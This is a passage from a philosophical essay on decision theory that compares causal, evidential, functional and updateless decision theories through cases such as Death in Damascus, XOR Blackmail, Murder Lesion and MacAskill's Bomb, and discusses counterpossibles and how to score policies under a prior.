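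In the longer manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein say that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided for anyone to treat it as "dispositive". They look instead for cases in which CDT or EDT gives plainly bad advice, treat people's verdicts on those cases as data, and ask which theory fits. They say that if FDT becomes the consensus on that basis, one-boxing should become the consensus too. This approach doesn't assume that one-boxing is right, but it may still assume FDT's counterfactuals, depending on where the clearer verdicts come from.

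### A case against EDT

Their case against EDT is XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and foresees whether she would pay him $1,000 if he sent her a letter. He sends the letter if and only if the house has no termites and she would pay, or it has termites and she wouldn't. He explains all this in the letter, and she receives it.

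An EDT agent pays, because paying would be excellent evidence that she has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying can't get rid of termites. Soares and Levinstein prefer this case to the smoking lesion because it doesn't require anyone to be ignorant of her own desires. They think it shows that EDT is "fatally flawed".

Actual losses give less support than one might expect. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor never errs. Homeowners disposed to refuse lose $10,000 on average, all of it to termites. Those disposed to pay lose $10,990, because they have the same average termite losses and the 99% without termites each get a letter and pay $1,000. Among people who have received a letter, however, each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $1,000,000. As with the one-boxers and two-boxers, the ranking depends on whom we average over, and an EDT agent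 who has received the letter will prefer the comparison among recipients.

### Death in Damascus

Soares and Levinstein begin their argument against CDT with a variant of a case by Gibbard and Harper. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she dies if she and Death are in the same city. She values her life at $1,000. Death chose his city yesterday and can't change it, but he predicts perfectly what she will do.

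| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Pay $1 and flee | $999 | −$1 |

A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed as she compares her options. If *d* is her credence that he will be in Damascus, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *d*) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × *d* − $1. Suppose she is at first 90% confident that she will stay, and therefore 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But as she becomes inclined to flee, she must expect Death to be in Aleppo instead, and staying begins to look better.

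Joyce and Arntzenius, drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, have her revise her beliefs until the two acts have equal expected value, which happens when *d* is 0.5005. Joyce says that either act is then permissible. Arntzenius thinks that CDT has then determined only what she should believe, not which act is rational. Soares and Levinstein assume that she chooses by flipping a mental coin weighted to match her credences, and that Death can foresee how it lands. She therefore stays with probability 0.5005 and otherwise pays $1 to flee, and she dies either way.

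An FDT agent reasons that if her algorithm's output were different, Death's location would be too. She gets nothing if she stays and loses $1 if she flees, so she stays, as an EDT agent does. The CDT agent's mistake, if it is one, costs her about 50 cents on average. On Joyce's view the CDT agent could also stay, so CDT permits her to waste the dollar but doesn't require it.

By the end of her deliberation, she values each act at $499.50, although she knows that she will end up with either nothing or −$1. Whether she stays or flees, it is true on the causal reading that she would have lived if she had done the other. Soares and Levinstein call this "cold comfort", since she will always die and knows it, and they ask why she should pay $1 when she doesn't have to.

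### The coin and the mountain

Soares and Levinstein illustrate the problem with a case from Ahmed. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1, which she can use to choose her city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. She is certain to die without the coin and has an even chance of surviving with it.

CDT tells her to refuse the coin. If *d* is her probability that Death is in Damascus, staying there is worth $1,000 × (1 − *d*) and going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × *d*, so whatever she believes, at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin costs $1 and gives her an even chance of missing Death wherever he is, so it is always worth $499, which is less than at least one of the free options.

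Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse the coin. They are probably right that more people would buy it than would take one box, but they cite no survey. In an undergraduate dissertation, *On Dicing with Death*, Lu reports that the few papers discussing the case mostly accept Ahmed's verdict, but Lu rejects it. Lu argues that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can foresee so much but not the coin's outcome, and that the intuition in favour of buying weakens once we try out such explanations.

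Soares and Levinstein also allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin. They therefore offer a third case, Death on Olympus, which is meant to count against every standard version. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel free to Aleppo, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is again worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, however, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Her payoffs are:

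| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

In every column, both cities are better than the mountain. A CDT agent therefore won't climb, however she decides between the cities. Death meets her in the one she chooses, and she gets $0. An FDT agent expects Death wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets $500.

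An EDT agent also climbs, but Soares and Levinstein say that only FDT recommends climbing for the right reasons, because it treats Death's location as depending on the agent's algorithm and not merely as correlated with her act. Since EDT and FDT agents both get $500, this advantage has nothing to do with winning.

### Checking the three comparisons

The agent can infer from Death's announcement and his record that she is going to die, without relying on a counterfactual. But when we say that she shouldn't have paid the $1, or that she should have bought the coin, we compare what she did with something she didn't do. So we can check these comparisons as we checked Irene's and Rachel's boasts.

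For someone who does what Soares and Levinstein criticise, the table shows what she would have got from the act they favour. It assumes she knows what she has chosen, and therefore where Death will be.

| What she does | What she gets | Favoured act, on the evidential or functional reading | Favoured act, on the causal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus: pays to flee | −$1 | Staying: $0 | Staying: $1,000 |
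| Random Coin: stays without the coin | $0 | Buying the coin: $499 | Buying the coin: $499 |
| Death on Olympus: stays in Damascus | $0 | Climbing: $500 | Climbing: −$1 |

In the first two cases, the favoured act comes out better on all three readings. This differs from Newcomb's problem, where Rachel can look back and say that she took the most she could get. The woman who fled to Aleppo can't say this even by CDT's standard, because she now knows that Death is in Aleppo too. Soares and Levinstein have found cases in which CDT's followers must judge their own choices to be mistakes.

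The acts Soares and Levinstein favour do no better by that standard. On the causal reading, someone who stays in Damascus would have got $999 by fleeing. Someone who buys the coin, and thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, would have been $1 better off without it. So on this reading, every option is worse than some alternative once the agent has chosen it. That is a reason to doubt that CDT can guide people in such cases, but it doesn't show that FDT's counterfactuals are the right ones. While the agent is still deliberating, though, with her credence at the balancing point, staying and fleeing are equally good on the causal reading, and buying the coin is $1 worse.

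In the Olympus case, the ranking reverses between readings, as it did for Irene and Rachel. The woman who stayed in Damascus can say that she would have lost $1 on the mountain, and the climber would have got $1,000 in either city. A causal decision theorist who accepts that two-boxers end up poorer has little reason to find this case more troubling, and if anything may find it less so, because the climber gives up half of what she could have had, while a one-boxer with a full box gives up about a thousandth.

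So the clearer verdicts come from cases that count against only some versions of CDT. To find a case that counts against all of them, Soares and Levinstein needed an act that causal reasoning always ranks below the alternatives. People disagree about one-boxing because causal reasoning ranks it that way too.

### Murder Lesion

The last of their cases comes from Joyce and was supposed to be a problem for FDT. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot, Alfred, and must decide whether to shoot. If she hits him, life in her country will improve by 10 units. If she misses, he will take revenge and life will worsen by 30. One in five people has a brain lesion that strengthens their resolve but makes their hands tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. One in ten of the others shoot, and they always hit.

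So out of 100 people, 16 shoot and miss, and 8 shoot and hit. Those who shoot average about −16.7, and those who don't get 0. But if an agent gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion and holds that chance fixed, shooting is worth 0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

A CDT agent can't settle on shooting, because her inclination to shoot is evidence that she has the lesion. She revises her beliefs until her credence in the lesion is 25%, at which point shooting and not shooting are both worth 0. Soares and Levinstein say that she then shoots with a probability of 25%, however strong the correlation. That figure is right only when the correlation is nearly perfect. In the case as described, two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion and one in 19 of the others does, so a 25% credence in the lesion corresponds to about a 32% chance of shooting. When the correlation is nearly perfect, she shoots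 a quarter of the time, almost always misses, and averages −7.5. Soares and Levinstein object that she does "predictably worse" than people who never shoot, which they think is irrational.

Soares and Levinstein argue that FDT avoids this trouble. They say the lesion can't affect what FDT recommends, because FDT is a fixed function of the agent's beliefs and values, so it must affect her behaviour in some other way that the story doesn't specify. In the version they work out, everyone has a built-in tendency either to shoot or to hold fire, and people with the lesion are more likely to have the tendency to shoot. With probability *y* this tendency takes over, and otherwise the agent does what FDT recommends. When FDT does have control, the chance of a lesion is still 20%, so advice to shoot adds 2 × (1 − *y*) on average, and FDT recommends shooting.

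(This alters the case. If everyone worked this way and only one in ten of those without the lesion shot, at least nine in ten of those with it would have to. Soares and Levinstein do warn that different ways of filling in the details give different problems.)

Some figures help to show what their answer does to the score. Suppose that the tendency to shoot is found in 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of the rest, and that tendencies override FDT's advice 90% of the time. The averages are then:

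| | FDT advises shooting | FDT advises holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| People who shoot | −11.8 | −17.7 |
| People who hold fire | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | −3.94 | −4.14 |

People who shoot do much worse than people who don't, whatever FDT advises, but the population does slightly better when FDT advises shooting. Soares and Levinstein therefore discount the shooters' low earnings, attributing them to "factors outside of fdt's control".

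This is reasonable, but two-boxers explain away the one-boxers' money in the same way. Rachel says that she is poorer because of what was in her account, which she couldn't control when she chose. Soares and Levinstein also don't make the same allowance for CDT. They complain that CDT agents do worse than people who never shoot, but hardly anyone in that group has the lesion.

Soares and Levinstein could answer that a lesion differs from a prediction because changing the advice changes what Newcomb's predictor expects but doesn't change who has the lesion. But as with Rachel's change of mind, a two-boxer will accept this only if the advice changes before the prediction. She will say that after the prediction, the contents of the box are as fixed as a lesion. Both sides ignore differences in earnings that come from things outside the agent's control, but they disagree about which things those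 are because each side uses the disputed counterfactuals to decide.

### Soares's exchange with a commenter

Soares had discussed much of this with an anonymous commenter in April 2017, in an exchange MIRI published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. The commenter, arguing from game theory, suspected that Death in Damascus is incoherent for a CDT agent, because either Death will sometimes miss her, or she will be wrong about what she is going to do, or she will fail to make the best response to her own beliefs. A problem that rules out normal rationality seems a poor test of a theory of rationality.

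Soares replied that "best response" already relies on CDT's counterfactuals. Under FDT's counterfactuals, the best response to believing that one will stay is to stay. We can't say which response is best without a view about what would follow from each, and Soares called how to form that view "the very point under contention". Soares, one of FDT's main defenders, thus made the charge of circularity himself two years before MacAskill's note, against someone who had taken CDT's reading for granted. The charge applies equally to anyone who takes FDT's reading for granted.

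Soares saw a "pre-theoretic advantage" for FDT here, since FDT agents can have correct beliefs about themselves and still respond optimally to them in more problems than CDT agents can. This is a better argument than comparing how much money agents make, because it depends only on whether agents can meet their own theory's standard. But an EDT agent has the same advantage in Death in Damascus.

The commenter also thought it unfair to assume that a CDT agent wouldn't notice that escape is impossible. Soares agreed that she knows this, but said that CDT's formula still requires her to evaluate her acts as though she might escape. For him the question is which impossibilities to imagine, not whether to imagine any. If an agent is a deterministic program, only one of its "options" can really happen, so it has to imagine impossibilities whenever it deliberates.

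Soares gave an example in which EDT gets this wrong. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then need $1,000 of hospital treatment. She also knows that she will take the $100 if and only if the ray hits her. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, which makes the supposed fact about her true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100, which shows that the supposed fact was false. Soares concluded that a good theory makes some bad situations impossible for its followers.

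This is hard to count as a win, though, because by his own account CDT and FDT agents can't be in the problem he describes. The EDT agent's trouble also comes from her initial beliefs about herself. If she had believed that she would take the $1 only when hit by the ray, she would have taken the $100, and that belief would have been correct too.

Towards the end of the MIRI exchange, the commenter granted that FDT is best in advance, but said that someone who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she has learned. Soares replied that CDT agents should agree to behave like FDT agents in problems that begin in their future. He also gave an example of a problem that began in the past. A researcher has copied a wealthy AI system's source code and may release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to the system and the same to himself, unless the system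 pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system may rewrite itself before he decides, but he bases his prediction on the original code. A CDT system gains nothing by rewriting itself to refuse, since that can't change the copy, so it pays. An FDT system refuses, and a researcher who foresees this doesn't release the virus.

Soares added that he could give this argument only "from a pre-theoretic vantage point", because CDT is internally consistent and no argument would lead a true CDT agent to give it up for problems that began in its past. He thought such cases matter because people aren't true CDT agents and have more basic intuitions about which acts are bad. This concession seems right, and it limits whom his cases with Levinstein can persuade. The cases appeal to the sense that it is a mistake to pay, or to die without having bought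 the coin. That may persuade someone who has not yet chosen a theory, but a committed causal decision theorist can consistently say that the feeling is misleading.

### Imagining that a fixed algorithm gives a different output

If the question is which impossibilities to imagine, FDT's defenders need to explain the ones they use. Soares and Levinstein represent the agent's algorithm as a mathematical function, which can have only one output for the same inputs. If that output is "one box", it is as impossible for the function to output "two boxes" as for 6288 + 1048 to equal something other than 7336. Yet FDT requires the agent to consider what would happen if the function did output "two boxes".

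Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. They usually assess a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which the "if" clause is true. A counterpossible has no such worlds, so on the standard theory it is trivially true. An agent whose algorithm outputs "one box" could then truly say that if it had output "two boxes" she would have found the million, and also that she would have found nothing.

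MacAskill presses the difficulty in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. When he tries to imagine the nearest world in which a truth of arithmetic is false, he has to imagine mathematics and the laws of nature changing too, which leaves a world with no atoms and nothing of value. FDT's defenders don't want an agent to imagine this when she considers taking the other box. Until they say what she should imagine, he regards FDT as "a promissory note".

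Soares and Levinstein admit, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that this theory is missing. They also admit that nobody can yet say when two different algorithms are similar enough for one to depend on the other. They maintain that it is clear what depends on what in their own cases, because copies of a function must give the same output. This is plausible for perfect copies, but it leaves much unsettled even in these cases.

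One gap is in XOR Blackmail, where two calculations of the same loss differ. In the longer manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent whose algorithm outputs "pay" loses $1,001,000 if she has termites, as though she would still have the letter. In the exchange with the commenter, Soares said that she would get no letter and would lose only the $1,000,000. Refusing to pay is better on both calculations. But the first holds fixed what she has observed while varying her algorithm's output, and the second does not. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, that difference determines whether FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

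Another question concerns predictors that don't copy the agent's decision procedure. In 2017 Soares and Levinstein said that good predictors use the same procedure as the agent, or a similar one. In the longer manuscript they say that even an appointment book depends on her algorithm, provided she thinks it reliably predicts where she will be. This partly answers MacAskill's objection that most predictors don't run the agent's algorithm. But they also say that an FDT agent should take both boxes if the predictor goes only by eye colour, even if 99% of people with her eye colour take both. Presumably the difference is that if she had been going to choose differently, the book's entry would have been different but her eye colour would not. That distinction is sensible, but it relies on another counterfactual of the kind that needs explaining.

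Their treatment of a case from the philosopher Andy Egan raises the same issue. An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein say that being a psychopath means being disposed to do such things. On that view, whether she is a psychopath depends on her algorithm, so FDT tells her not to press. They acknowledge that one could instead treat psychopathy like the lesion, as something that partly controls her actions while bypassing her reasoning. FDT may then give different advice.

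### Kocurek on counterpossibles

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek thinks FDT's defenders have made the problem harder than it needs to be. He is a causal decision theorist and disagrees with FDT's verdicts, but he grants them for the sake of argument. His main point is that "my algorithm" is ambiguous in the same way as "the number of planets". The number of planets could have been odd, since there could have been seven, even though the actual number, eight, couldn't have been odd.

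Similarly, "if my algorithm had output two boxes" may be about the particular function the agent actually uses (the *de re* reading), in which case the supposition is impossible. Or it may be about whichever algorithm she would have been using (the *de dicto* reading), and there are possible worlds in which she uses a different algorithm that outputs "two boxes". Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading is enough to give the verdicts FDT's defenders want: take one box, smoke despite the possible lesion, and stay in Damascus.

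He thinks it also suits human beings better, because hardly anyone knows which algorithm she uses. The impossible version is relevant only to an agent who is certain which function represents her decision-making and certain that she would still use it whatever it recommended. A person might reach this certainty after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming wholly convinced of a decision theory. It may be more common among artificial agents that can read their own source code, the agents FDT's developers first had in mind. Soares and Levinstein seem to be describing such an agent when they write about what would happen if *FDT itself* gave a different output.

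Kocurek's suggestion makes FDT's counterfactuals easier to accept, but also easier to dismiss as irrelevant to an agent's choice. Rachel can agree that if she had been using a different algorithm, the psychologist would have expected her to refuse the $1,000 and she would be rich. She admitted much the same to Irene when she said she wished she were the refusing type. But this possible version of the counterfactual is about being a different sort of agent, and Rachel will ask why it should guide her choice as the agent she is. The impossible version at least concerns the algorithm she actually has.

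Kocurek lists several theories that could supply the impossible version for agents who do need it. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and ask which are most similar to ours. Others extend causal diagrams to include mathematical facts. His own approach, developed partly with Ethan Jerzak, treats someone who supposes an impossibility as temporarily reinterpreting her words. To assess a counterpossible, she considers other interpretations on which the "if" clause is true and checks whether the rest is true too.

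This helps with Schwarz's technical worry that supposing an impossibility may break the rules of probability. If an agent supposes that *A* and not-*A* are both true, she seems to give each a probability of 1, but the two probabilities should add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the "not" in her supposition needn't mean what it means in the rules. We can describe her as using "not" in a deviant way while we use it in the ordinary way, and her probabilities then obey the rules as we state them.

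Kocurek says less about how an agent should find out which counterpossibles are true. Researchers have methods for discovering what causes what, but nothing comparable for discovering what depends on a mathematical fact. He says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable and that the context affects which ones, so the problem "lingers". He doubts that any one ordering or diagram works in every case. He suggests that artificial agents might use ordinary machine learning to learn which orderings or diagrams bring the most utility in typical situations.

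Having these agents choose their counterfactuals by how well the agents do would reverse the order of Soares and Levinstein's argument, which uses FDT's counterfactuals to explain why FDT's followers do well. Someone would have to decide how to score the agents before they had any counterfactuals to score with. If the training rewarded whatever had gone with high payoffs in the past, the agents might end up with EDT's reading, as Oesterheld's learner does.

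## Choosing the problems and the starting probabilities

Someone who wants to train agents by their results has to choose a score before training starts. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski proposes that a theory does well on a problem if it gives its followers the highest expected utility under the prior, meaning the probabilities that hold before the agent observes anything in the problem. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". We then judge agents by how they do across the whole construction, not only from the point where the problem's description begins.

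### Scoring policies under the prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2009, chooses by this score. The agent picks a policy, which is a rule assigning an act to every situation she might observe, and then does whatever the policy prescribes for the situation she is in. Write π for a policy and *h* for a complete way the problem could go. The score is

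V(π) = Σ P(*h* if π) × U(*h*),

where P is the prior and the sum runs over all the ways things could go. The agent doesn't revise P when she observes something, which is why the theory is "updateless". Her observation only tells her which part of the policy to carry out.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that an agent who chooses policies never does worse under the prior than one who reconsiders after each observation, and sometimes does better. The first agent can always adopt the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, but the second can't always carry out the best policy, because she may observe something that makes her want to abandon it. They add that UDT, like FDT, requires the agent to compare options by varying the output of her algorithm and not just her physical act.

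Demski treats FDT as an umbrella term for theories of this kind and UDT as the clearer example. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does better, he takes them to mean that its followers act as UDT recommends. MacAskill finds it striking that their paper never mentions this standard. Demski explains that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to focus on the hardest cases, in which the agent is uncertain about logic or mathematics and her expected utility under the prior is no longer clear.

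MacAskill also thinks that the standard is wrong, and that FDT does badly by it. Suppose he once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. The avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility under his prior, but he should clearly choose hummus.

Demski replies that the objection depends on scoring an act, when we should score a policy. Suppose the prior probability that MacAskill prefers avocado is 70%, and that a sandwich is worth 1 if he prefers it and 0 otherwise. Always choosing avocado then scores 0.7, always choosing hummus scores 0.3, and tasting both before choosing the one he prefers scores 1. The best policy under the prior is therefore to taste both, and to eat hummus if he finds that he prefers it.

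This answers the sandwich objection completely, and it also shows when updateless choice is unusual. Suppose that the agent's policy has no influence on what she will observe, and that what happens after an observation *o* depends only on what she does then. The score breaks up into separate terms:

V(π) = Σ P(*o*) × EU(π(*o*) given *o*).

She can maximise each term separately by choosing the best act for each observation, so she acts exactly as an agent who updates would. The two differ only if what she would do after an observation affects how likely she is to make that observation, or what happens after some other observation. Predictors who act on their predictions create both kinds of case.

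### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT uses a case of this sort. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb, and taking it will burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent to predict her choice. If the simulation chose Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left; otherwise the predictor left it empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times, and left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

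Under CDT and EDT, the agent should pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her algorithm had output "Left", the simulation would have chosen Left too and there would be no bomb.

Suppose for now that the simulation also saw a bomb, and let *D* be the cost of this death in dollars. An agent whose policy is to take Left even if she sees a bomb will find one only when the predictor errs, so her expected cost under the prior is 10⁻²⁴ × *D*. An agent whose policy is to take Right will almost always find a bomb and pay $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless death costs more than $10²⁶. If she values her life at $10 million, the expected cost of taking Left is a tiny fraction of a cent. But once she has seen the bomb, Left costs her *D* for certain and Right costs $100.

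MacAskill draws on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows exactly what situation she is in and what she will get from each act should choose the act that gives her the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this. Some object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He answers that we can treat the agent's evidence as certain, or restate the principle for cases of near certainty.

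Demski compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who made a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now complains that it was a bad bet. Another commenter, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* for MIRI, compares MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane foolish for boarding it. Both are right that we should judge a gamble by the odds when it was made. But the agent with the bomb, unlike the gambler and the passengers, still has a choice to make. If a casino let losing gamblers cancel their bets for a small fee, they would be sensible to pay it. Demski has to say that an agent who cancels must already have been the sort of agent who cancels, and that the predictor would have treated such an agent differently. A causal decision theorist will accept this but deny that it bears on what she should do now.

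The same commenter gives a milder example. A predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you win, he owes you $2, and if you lose, you owe him $1, but either of you can refuse to pay. He will pay only if he predicts that you would have paid had you lost. Suppose you lose. Paying now only costs you $1, so by Guaranteed Payoffs you should refuse. But people who refuse average nothing, because he doesn't pay them when they win, while people who pay gain an average of 50 cents a bet. Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver who has brought you out of the desert, or leaving the $1,000 when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full. Several commenters took these results as reasons to reject the principle.

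One of them said that Guaranteed Payoffs just assumes CDT. That isn't quite right, since an EDT agent who sees the bomb also pays the $100. But the principle does rely on a disputed counterfactual, because it depends on what the agent will get from each act, including the one she won't perform. On the functional reading, she can be certain that there is a bomb in Left and still hold that if her algorithm had output "Left", she would have faced an empty box. MacAskill may be right to find this absurd, but he can't use Guaranteed Payoffs as a neutral test. He also says that FDT does very poorly in Bomb on any precise definition of "utility achieved", which is too strong, because FDT does better on Demski's definition.

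The horror of the case may also distort our judgement. One commenter points out that most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they take much larger risks every day. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right on seeing the fine costs $99. Once the agent sees that Left carries the fine, taking Left costs $1,000 and taking Right costs $100. At least some people find taking Left less crazy in this version, but Guaranteed Payoffs still forbids it. So MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on the fire, though the fire probably made it more persuasive.

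### What the simulated agent sees

A further comment on MacAskill's note identifies a gap in the story. The boxes are open, so the simulation must have seen something in Left, and MacAskill doesn't say what. The answer changes which policy is best:

| Policy | Expected cost if the simulation sees a bomb | Expected cost if the simulation sees no bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left whatever she sees | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* |
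| Take Right if she sees a bomb, otherwise Left | about $100 | $10⁻²² |
| Take Right whatever she sees | $100 | $100 |

If the simulation sees no bomb, a sensible agent's simulation takes Left, so the agent nearly always finds Left empty. When the agent sees a bomb, the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion, and paying $100 is also right by UDT's standard. MacAskill's objection therefore applies to UDT only if the simulation sees a bomb.

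In that version, however, an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is real or simulated. The commenter imagines someone who cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is simulated, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right. UDT can't represent her preferences, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world, with no marker for which person in them is "me". Human beings may well be selfish in this way, so the commenter thinks a version of MacAskill's argument succeeds for them.

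Another commenter assumes that the agent cares about the real person and argues that she should take Left because she is almost certainly the simulation. But how likely she is to be the simulation depends on what she expects to do. If she would take Left on seeing a bomb, the simulation always sees one and the real agent almost never does, so she is very probably the simulation. If she would take Right, both nearly always see a bomb, and she might reasonably put the chance that she is real at about a half. Taking Left would then mean an even chance of burning the real person to save her $100. So an agent who expects to take Right has a good causal reason to do so, even if she thinks she may be a simulation.

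### Where the problem begins

Demski accepts that UDT in a sense "changes the problem", since MacAskill starts his story after the agent has seen the bomb. He thinks the change is legitimate because MacAskill gives the predictor's error rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. If MacAskill had said only that Left means death and Right costs $100, CDT and EDT agents would have considered it the same problem, but an FDT agent would have thought it radically different. Whether two people face the same problem therefore depends on which decision theory is used to judge.

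Even someone with no wish to defend FDT has good reason to ask for a construction, because some stories describe situations that nobody could set up. MacDermott and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in which the predictor forecasts simply whether the agent will take one box. Suppose the agent's rule is to take one box if and only if the million is missing. If the predictor forecasts one box, he puts in the million and she takes both. If he forecasts two, he leaves it out and she takes one. He is always wrong, so we can't also stipulate that he is right 99% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having him predict what she would do *on seeing a full box*. That is a fact about her decision rule, so he can forecast it without circularity. Bomb has a similar problem if the predictor has to foresee both what her own note will say and how the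 agent will respond to it.

But requiring a construction doesn't determine where it should begin. We could start Bomb before the predictor runs her simulation, as Demski does, or after the predictor has died but before the agent looks into the boxes. Let *b* be the probability, at that later point, that Left contains a bomb. If the contents no longer vary with the agent's policy, always taking Left has an expected cost of *b* × *D*, while taking Right only if she sees a bomb has an expected cost of *b* × $100. The second policy is then better for any *b* above zero, provided that she would pay more than $100 to stay alive. We are still scoring policies under probabilities that the agent held before looking.

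The choice of starting point also affects the prior. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which is similar to the bet on a coin. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so UDT tells her to pay. It gives the same advice whenever the prior probability of heads is above about 1%.

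The natural starting probability for an ordinary coin is 50%. The choice is harder in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, a post by the pseudonymous cousin_it (2014). There the predictor uses a "logical coin", such as whether some distant digit of π is even, which the agent could check by a long calculation. An agent who hasn't done the calculation may give each answer 50%, but one who has will know that "heads" was never possible. To score her policy, we must first decide which of these is the prior, which depends on how much mathematics she knew at the start, and the description of the problem leaves that open.

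### Two trees for Newcomb's problem

For problems without this complication, the post by cousin_it shows how to make UDT exact with a tool from game theory. We draw the problem as a tree. At some points chance determines the branch, with stated probabilities, and at others the agent chooses it. Every path ends in a utility. If the agent can't tell two of her decision points apart, her policy must treat them alike. The best policy is the one with the highest average utility over the whole tree, and a computer could find it.

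In this setting, Demski considers the claim that UDT is optimal "completely well-defined". He says that UDT amounts to choosing the best strategy for the whole tree. CDT also requires what game theorists call subgame-optimality, which means that the agent's plan must be the best one from each later point onward as well.

We can draw Newcomb's problem, with its opaque box, in two ways:

- **The prediction as a function of the policy.** The agent's policy applies at two points, once when the predictor models her and again when she chooses. Chance determines only whether the predictor gets her right (99%) or wrong (1%). A policy of taking one box scores $990,000, and a policy of taking both scores $11,000.
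- **The contents as a fixed chance event.** Chance first fills the opaque box, with probability *q*, or leaves it empty. The agent then chooses without knowing which has happened. Taking one box scores *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both scores $1,000 more.

Each score is exact, and anyone who accepts a tree must accept its ranking. But the rankings are opposite, and one matches what we got from the evidential and functional readings of "if", while the other matches the causal reading.

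According to *Evidential and Causal Decision*, EDT and CDT can use the same formula for expected utility, in which the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by her credence in a state and adds up the results. But EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the act, while CDT requires states that are causally independent of it. "The predictor is right" meets EDT's requirement, because it has a 99% chance whichever act she performs. "The opaque box is full" meets CDT's, because she can't affect it. So whoever draws the tree chooses between the theories when deciding what to put at the first chance event. Similarly, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* says that in the simple decision procedure it uses to introduce UDT, one has to choose "dogmatically" between EDT and CDT at the outset, where they disagree, just to have a well-defined problem.

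Demski has a reasonable argument for the first tree. If we draw the second tree with *q* at 1%, to match an agent who takes both boxes, and then run one-boxers through it, the predictor will be wrong about 99% of them. With *q* at 99%, he will be wrong about 99% of the two-boxers. No single value makes him reliable about both, so the second tree can't represent Newcomb's problem for all kinds of agents.

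A causal decision theorist can accept this, because she meant the tree to describe the choice of one agent who arrives after the predictor has left, not a population. Like Rachel, she can accept the first tree as a ranking of types of agent without letting it guide her choice. People who agree on the tree can therefore agree on the score, but people who disagree about Newcomb's problem have no reason to agree on the tree.

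Soares and Fallenstein also argue against leaving an AI system to improve its own decision theory. As with Rachel's change of mind, the timing matters. Under CDT, an agent who will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself should become a cooperator before the copying but not after it, though its preferences stay the same. They conclude that maximising expected utility doesn't determine which act is best until we add a way of constructing counterfactuals, and they call the combination an "optimization target". Anyone who draws a tree for this problem has to decide whether the copy's choice belongs to the agent's policy or to chance, and that decision already supplies a way of constructing counterfactuals.

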